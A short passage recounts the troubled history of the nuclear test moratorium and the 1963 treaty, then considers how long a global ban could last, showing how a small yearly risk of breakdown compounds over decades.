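The nuclear test ban had a difficult start. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed, and in about two months it carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion ever made. It had evidently prepared while the others were still observing the pause. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, so the signatories could continue to improve their weapons. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

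The forum writer who expects ordinary regulation to be enough finds that most known global pauses have lasted about 50 years, partly because few began more than 50 years ago. They offer some guidance on a hundred-year ban but very little on a thousand-year one. The writer thinks a very long ban would depend less on policing than on persuading each new generation to keep it.

Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up to a large one over such periods. An agreement with a 3% chance of breaking down each year would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 22% chance of lasting fifty.
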